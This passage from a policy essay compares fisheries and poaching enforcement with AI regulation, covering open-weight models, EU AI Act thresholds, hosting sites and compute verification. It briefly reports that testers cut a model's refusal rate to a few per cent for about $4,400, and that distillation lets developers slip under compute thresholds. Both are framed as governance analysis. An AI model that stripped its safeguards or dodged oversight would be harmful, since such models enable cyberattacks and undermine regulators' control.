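Porpoise deaths in the Gulf of Maine area were more than twice the acceptable rate over the two seasons that counted, according to WindCheck. Officials then announced the group penalty, a two-month closure that applied to everyone, even though more boats were now using pingers. Fishermen told Saving Seafood that the decision was based on flawed data and that the process wasn't transparent. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Harbor Porpoise Take Reduction Plan*, the government dropped the closure policy in 2013 because the team that had proposed it agreed that the policy's targets no longer matched the number of porpoises a compliant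 fleet would kill. Porpoise deaths have kept falling since and are well below the legal limit.

A group penalty should therefore depend on something the group controls. A fleet controls how many pingers it uses, but only partly controls how many porpoises swim into its nets. Honest members also need a way to show that they complied, or the penalty will punish people whose cooperation enforcement depends on.

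### The human cost of armed patrols

Some wildlife agencies have instead given rangers military weapons, training and tactics. In 2015, the former president of Mozambique, Joaquim Chissano, said that South African rangers had killed nearly 500 Mozambican poachers in five years. South Africa still lost more than 1,000 rhinos in each of the last three years of that period, though nobody knows how many it would have lost with gentler policing.

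Tanzania sent soldiers and police after poachers in October 2013 and suspended the operation within weeks. A parliamentary inquiry found that security forces had killed 13 civilians and tortured and raped others. Four ministers lost their posts.

An agency that uses violence also loses information from local people. The sociologist Annette Hübschle interviewed rhino poachers and people living near South African parks, and found that some saw poachers as fighting an unjust system that valued animals above their families. People who think this way are unlikely to help rangers. The loss can be large. In Sumatra's Kerinci Seblat National Park, Matthew Linkie and colleagues found that patrols acting on tips from local people detected over 40 per cent more snares than routine patrols.

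Defenders reply that rangers often face people with automatic rifles. In April 2020, an armed group killed 12 rangers and five other people at Virunga National Park in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They argue that a government can't ask unarmed staff to patrol such a place, and that the last elephants could be killed before community projects win people over. A Tanzanian minister said that poachers had killed two elephants during the 2013 operation and 60 in the two months after it stopped.

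That figure suggests that the operation deterred poachers while it lasted, but it compares one month with two and came from an official who wanted to resume the operation. The argument for armed rangers is convincing where armed gangs operate, but weak where the poachers are villagers who set snares for meat, and it doesn't justify abuse. An AI regulator could make a milder version of the same mistake by threatening hobbyists with prison for minor violations. It could then lose the cooperation of the people most likely to notice a serious violation.

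### Models that anyone can download

The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) investigated how American companies use open-weight models from China. Their November report explains that these models are hard to trace because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one company's software may download the same model many times, while another company can download it once and serve millions of people.

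The three companies in the report use Chinese models in different ways. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built the main model in Cursor, its popular coding tool, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) recounts that the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so financial records would not have revealed that they used the models.

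None of this is evidence that the companies broke the law. The committees' Republican chairmen want to reduce American dependence on China, and chose the companies as examples of it. But the report shows that even Congress needed document requests and briefings to learn which models three well-known companies were running. Smaller operators are far more numerous. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, holds more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen alone, according to AI Productivity.

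Altering a model can also be very cheap. The committees cite an assessment that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The model originally refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests, but testers cut that to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400.

### What EU law asks of people who alter a model

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the original developer of a general-purpose model, but someone who modifies the model can also become a provider with duties of their own. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original took, the cutoff is a third of a fixed threshold.

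The new provider must then document the changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but only for the alteration. If the original is one of the most capable models, the new provider must also assess and reduce the model's risks. The Act waives some of the paperwork for models under a free and open-source licence, but not for the most capable ones.

This spares almost all small operators, which is sensible when someone is only teaching a model plumbing terms. But the compute used to alter a model is a poor measure of the danger. At $2 an hour, $4,400 would rent an H100 for 2,200 hours, enough for roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations. When a model was trained with 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for its most capable class, someone who alters it becomes a provider only by using more than 3.3 × 10²⁴. They could therefore remove the safeguards with about a thousandth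 of that compute.

Other parts of the Act can still apply. It bans certain uses of AI whoever built the model, and a company that turns a model into a system for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, has duties for that system. These rules cover what operators do with a model, so they apply even to someone who made only a small change. They don't stop anyone from publishing a model that lacks safeguards, which others could then misuse. A rule aimed at that danger would have to depend on what the alteration did, for example whether it was meant to remove protections against helping with cyberattacks.

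### Hosting sites and payment firms

Most people who share altered models use a few websites, so regulating those sites would reach far more operators than inspecting operators individually. Cloud providers can similarly check their customers for a regulator. A site could test the most popular uploads, remove those made for serious harm, and require each uploader to name the original model. The site could verify that name by comparing the two models' weights, since a lightly altered model's weights stay close to those of the original.

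The checks need not cover every model. Osborne, Ding and Kirk found in 2024 that 1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99 per cent of downloads. If the same is true of Qwen's derivatives, a site could cover nearly all downloads by testing about 1,000 of the 100,000. This would miss a dangerous model that only a few criminals wanted, so the site would also need to respond quickly to reports about rarely downloaded models.

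Payment firms have shown that they can influence these sites. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, lost its card processor in May 2025 over sexual content, and that month it banned models made to imitate real people. But by July, 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Requiring sites to tell each other about removals would make the models harder to move. Sharing exact digital fingerprints wouldn't be enough, because changing a single weight changes a file's fingerprint. People could also still pass files to each other directly.

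Payment firms are a cruder tool. They can cut off a service that sells access to a dangerous model, but they can't stop someone who gives the model away. They also have little reason to judge borderline cases carefully, since a small lawful customer is worth less to them than avoiding a scandal. A regulator should therefore tell them which services to block, with a right of appeal, rather than ask them to decide which models are safe.

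### Customers, codes and tips

Business customers could press suppliers to comply without any new agency. The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would let a buyer refuse one with a poor safety record. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one embedded in a larger system could take six months, so a buyer's threat to leave would often be credible. But in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery says that companies will ignore safety to save money up front. They may be harder to persuade than Chile's hake buyers, especially when the risk falls mostly on strangers. If government contracts required disclosure, suppliers would have a reason to keep the list even if private buyers never asked for it.

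A shared industry code depends much more on a community. Members must know who belongs, notice when someone breaks the code and be able to exclude that person from something they value. A fishing port meets these conditions fairly well, but people who alter AI models may use false names, live in different countries and never meet. Group liability would suit them even less, because blocking every version of a model would punish thousands of people who cannot influence the one who misuses it.

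Developers of open models have communities of a kind, with forums, reputations and admired contributors. But some of those communities value models without restrictions, and a person who strips out safeguards may gain respect. Peer pressure would then work against the rule, as it seems to in ports where many boats don't use their pingers. A code is more likely to work among companies that sell AI services to businesses, since they have reputations to protect and could lose a certificate that customers look for.

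Tip lines depend less on a community, because the person who reports a violation doesn't have to know the offender. The developer who recognised Moonshot's model inside Cursor was an outsider. Rivals, customers and security researchers could report models with undisclosed origins or missing safeguards in the same way. The gillnet skippers' answers suggest that people seldom report colleagues to the authorities, so a hosting site or an independent body might receive more tips than the police. Employees would also need the whistleblower protections that some AI laws now include.

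Incident reports could help operators who cause harm by accident. If 50 small companies each see an altered model give one customer dangerous medical advice, each may treat it as a fluke, while a central database would reveal the pattern. In American aviation, pilots send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A similar service for AI would need a short form, because a company with three employees has no compliance department, and a promise that an honest report won't lead to a fine. People who alter models to commit crimes wouldn't report themselves, so the police would have to start from the crime and trace it back to the model.

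## Where does the comparison break down?

Police who trace a crime to an altered AI model can arrest the person who used it, but they can't take the model back from everyone else who has a copy. Fisheries agencies have an easier task, because a depleted stock can usually recover if boats stop fishing it. They also have better measurements, and the technology they police changes more slowly. Governments that protect their own companies are a problem in both fields, though perhaps a worse one in AI.

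### How many violations are too many?

A fishery can survive a fair amount of cheating. Suppose scientists think that a cod stock can lose 10,000 tonnes a year and that 15 per cent of the catch will be illegal, which is within the range estimated for New England groundfish. Managers can then set the legal quota at 8,500 tonnes. Honest skippers lose income, but the stock is safe if the estimate is about right.

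A regulator can't make the same allowance for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments need to stop developers from training such models at all, because nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves more along the way. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, but the point about copying doesn't depend on that aim.

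The number of operators matters a great deal when one violation is too many. If each of *n* independent operators has a chance *v* of committing a grave violation in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*:

| Operators | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 200 | 87% | 63% |

To make 200 operators as safe overall as five, a regulator would have to cut each operator's yearly risk from 1 per cent to about 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000.

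The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the number of powerful models is growing quickly. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. These figures count models, and one developer may own several. Operators also aren't fully independent. If they all rely on the same flawed safety test, they may all fail in the same year. This correlation makes a year without any violation more likely but a bad year much worse.

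Many AI harms are more like illegal fishing, though. Suppose that 200 operators each enable $1 million of fraud a year, and that enforcement halves the amount. Victims save $100 million. Deterrence suits harms like this because each violation it prevents reduces the damage, even if others continue. It also has some value against irreversible harm, but if each of the 200 operators has an independent 1 per cent chance of a grave violation, halving that chance still leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

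Poachers can also do irreversible harm by wiping out a species, but species, like fish stocks, usually decline slowly enough for an agency to respond.

### No stock to count

Fisheries scientists can estimate how many fish are left by towing the same kind of net through sampled areas every year and combining the results with catch records and the ages of the fish. If the stock keeps shrinking, managers know that the quota is too high, boats are cheating or something else is killing the fish. *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections* (Scherrer and Galbraith, 2020) reports that regulation is improving the condition of most of the stocks that scientists assess.

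AI regulators have no agreed measure of the risk they are trying to reduce. If developers halved their training compute, nobody could say how much safer the public was. The carbon market that Christoph proposes as a model for AI doesn't have this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it. Regulators can therefore measure progress by the fall in emissions, which is about 47 per cent for those covered by the EU's scheme.

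The closest thing to a stock assessment may be a scale of AI capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. In simulations, the method could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also produced false alarms in 38 per cent of simulations without an acceleration.

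Even a perfect scale of capability wouldn't measure risk, because a more capable model may also have better safeguards or fewer users with bad intentions. Barnett says it is hard to translate test results into a level of risk, and even harder to decide where to set a firm limit.

One of Barnett's main worries is AI that can do AI research and so speed up its own development. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that there is no agreed measure of this either, and that each frontier developer reports different statistics. Tadepalli modelled whether better software alone, without more chips or researchers, could start a self-sustaining acceleration. It did in 49 per cent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability that it will happen. Learning how quickly AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45 per cent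 of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs together. A regulator could therefore enforce every testing rule without knowing whether this risk was growing or shrinking.

Incident reports can fill part of the gap by showing which kinds of failure are common, whether a fix worked and which operators have the same fault. If the regulator knows how many people use the services, reports can also show trends in frequent harms such as fraud. If incidents rise from 500 to 800 while users double from one million to two million, the rate falls from 500 to 400 per million users. But as with poaching records, a higher count may only mean better reporting.

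Reports are of little use for estimating the risk of disasters that haven't happened yet. After *N* operator-years without a catastrophe, an analyst can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly chance per operator is below about 3/*N*. Twenty developers that go five years without a catastrophe make 100 operator-years, so the yearly chance for each could still be as high as 3 per cent. Ruling out anything above 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 operator-years, or 15 years without a catastrophe for 200 operators. By then the models would be completely different. Near misses happen more often, but nobody knows what fraction of them would have ended in disaster.

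The contrast with fishing is only partial, because many fisheries agencies also enforce rules without knowing how well the fish are doing. Scherrer and Galbraith report that assessed stocks provide only about half of the world's reported catch, and researchers believe that the other stocks are in worse condition. An AI regulator with the same gap in its knowledge can still measure compliance, for example through covert test purchases, and estimate how many chips smugglers have diverted. But it can't assume that better compliance has reduced the gravest risks by the same amount.

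### Better nets and better algorithms

Fishing boats get better at catching fish every year, thanks to equipment such as GPS and echo-sounders. Palomares and Pauly (2019) analysed more than 50 studies of this "technological creep" and put the average gain at about 2 per cent a year, according to the University of British Columbia. At that rate, 10 boats have the fishing power of 20 after 35 years. *Technological development in fisheries management* gives a higher average of 3.2 per cent and adds that managers often ignore the increase.

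In AI, the equivalent gain is the fall in the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, as developers find better algorithms and better data. Estimates vary widely, but all of them are far above the figures for fishing:

| | Gain per year | Time to double | Gain after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing power (University of British Columbia) | 2% | 35 years | 6% |
| Training efficiency, low estimate | 3 times | 8 months | 27 times |
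| Training efficiency (Ho and colleagues) | 6 times | 5 months | 216 times |
| Training efficiency, high estimate | 60 times | 2 months | 216,000 times |

The low estimate comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and the high one from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Ho and colleagues give their central estimate a range of 1 to 50 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

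Two papers from autumn 2026 haven't settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling time of 4.5 months for training, or a factor of about 6 a year. Tadepalli's baseline is a factor of about 2.5 a year, but it mainly concerns the compute needed to run a model rather than train one.

A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated when efficiency improves this fast. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take 1.7 × 10²⁴ next year and about 5 × 10²² in three years. A developer could then match a model that EU law now puts in its most capable class with less than a hundredth of the threshold compute. Barnett thinks controls based on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. One Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10²² operations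 in a year, so if the sixfold trend continued, in about four years it could take a year to train a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today.

That is probably too fast for small operators. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more with more training compute: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage over an older design was about 6-fold in a very small training run and 26-fold in one 30 times larger. Someone with a single chip may therefore gain much less than a company with 100,000. However, the paper extrapolates from experiments that were tiny by modern standards to runs 100,000 times larger.

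Developers can also get around a training threshold without waiting for better algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how a company could train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. A company can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, without adding to the training total.

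Meanwhile, the largest developers keep using more compute, so more models exceed the same compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would soon exceed it and that the European Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission would have to raise the threshold to keep the rule focused on the few most advanced models, but lower it to keep covering models as capable as those it covers now, so a single threshold can't do both.

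Fisheries managers have a formula for the same problem. Scherrer and Galbraith set the allowed fishing effort at *F*/*q*, where *F* is the share of the fish that boats may remove and *q* is how efficiently they catch them. If *q* rises by 2 per cent, the permitted days at sea have to fall by about 2 per cent. They compare this constant tightening to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where she has to keep running to stay in the same place. In their simulations, better technology under weak regulation raised profits and kept catches steady for a while, which hid the decline in fish stocks.

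An AI regulator could likewise divide its compute threshold each year by that year's gain in efficiency. But if the yearly gain could be anywhere from 2-fold to 50-fold, the right threshold after two years could be anywhere from 1/4 to 1/2,500 of the original. Fisheries can avoid this calculation by limiting the catch instead of the days at sea. The equivalent for AI would be to test what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Those tests are imperfect, but they don't become obsolete just because training needs less compute. A compute threshold would still be useful for deciding which models to test first.

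Some fisheries have banned better technology. Until 1951, salmon fishers in Bristol Bay, Alaska, had to use boats without engines. Barnett's plan for restraining AI would similarly limit research that makes training more efficient, with regular interviews to check what researchers are working on. This ban would be much harder to enforce, because an inspector can hear an engine from the shore, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm in private and take it to another country.

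### Governments that want their own side to win

Enforcement depends on a government that wants people to obey. Some governments subsidize their fleets to fish far from home, for example by paying for fuel or new boats. Enric Sala and colleagues estimated in 2018 that more than half of the high-seas fishing grounds then in use would have been unprofitable without subsidies. In Becker's terms, a subsidy increases the gain from every trip, including the illegal ones. The government that pays the subsidy may also be responsible for punishing boats that fish illegally.

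Lenient flag states mostly want registration fees. A government with a subsidised fleet may also want jobs, food and a presence in disputed waters, so it has more reason to overlook violations. A World Trade Organization agreement, in force since September 2025, bans subsidies to vessels and operators found to have fished illegally, but it binds only members that have accepted it and relies on governments to make those findings.

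Governments have even stronger reasons to protect AI developers, which may bring them military power as well as money. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher EU compute threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The request was lawful, and independent experts also supported a revision, but it shows that governments can help their companies escape a rule by changing who it covers rather than by ignoring violations.

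The United States enforces chip controls against China while opposing international rules that would also bind American developers. China has little reason to stop chip smugglers. Both positions make sense if each country mainly wants to stay ahead of the other. Governments may therefore be much more willing to enforce norms that hold back a rival than norms that hold back their own companies.

Governments can also break AI rules, and checking their compliance may mean inspecting military sites, which fisheries inspectors rarely have to do. Barnett warns that states expecting a future ban might stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. A country that kept inspectors out but obeyed the ban would have trouble proving it, because its rivals couldn't see inside the data centres.

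Governments still have reasons to cooperate, since an AI model that helps criminals or escapes control could hurt the country that built it. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body that would monitor the safety of AI. Another 20 countries have signed the proposal and the EU has backed it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). But without the United States and China, such a body would have little access to the most important developers.

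### Where AI is easier to police

The concentration of AI gives regulators some advantages that no fisheries agency has. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, and China had 15 per cent. An agreement between two governments could cover about nine-tenths of that computing power, whereas dozens of flag states would have to agree on rules for fishing on the high seas.

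New chips are even easier to track. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that in 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated production of the most advanced chips, and that Samsung and Intel were the only other makers. Barnett adds that a handful of suppliers also control the specialized memory and machinery these factories need. A regulator that records every chip as it leaves the factory doesn't have to find it later, but fisheries regulators have no way to register wild fish at birth.

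The largest sites also use too much electricity to stay hidden. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, roughly the output of two nuclear reactors, and expected more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Utilities already meter that power, but the readings can't show what the computers are doing, because a climate simulation can use as much as a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of how often power readings would lead to a false accusation.

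These advantages are greatest for the few companies that train frontier models in one place. According to an Epoch AI article, most AI compute belongs to or serves someone else. Developers are also learning to split training between distant sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, small by frontier standards, on computers spread across continents. A developer could in theory have split the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, into 58 pieces of about 10²² operations each. Cloud companies would need to share their records to detect a run split like that.
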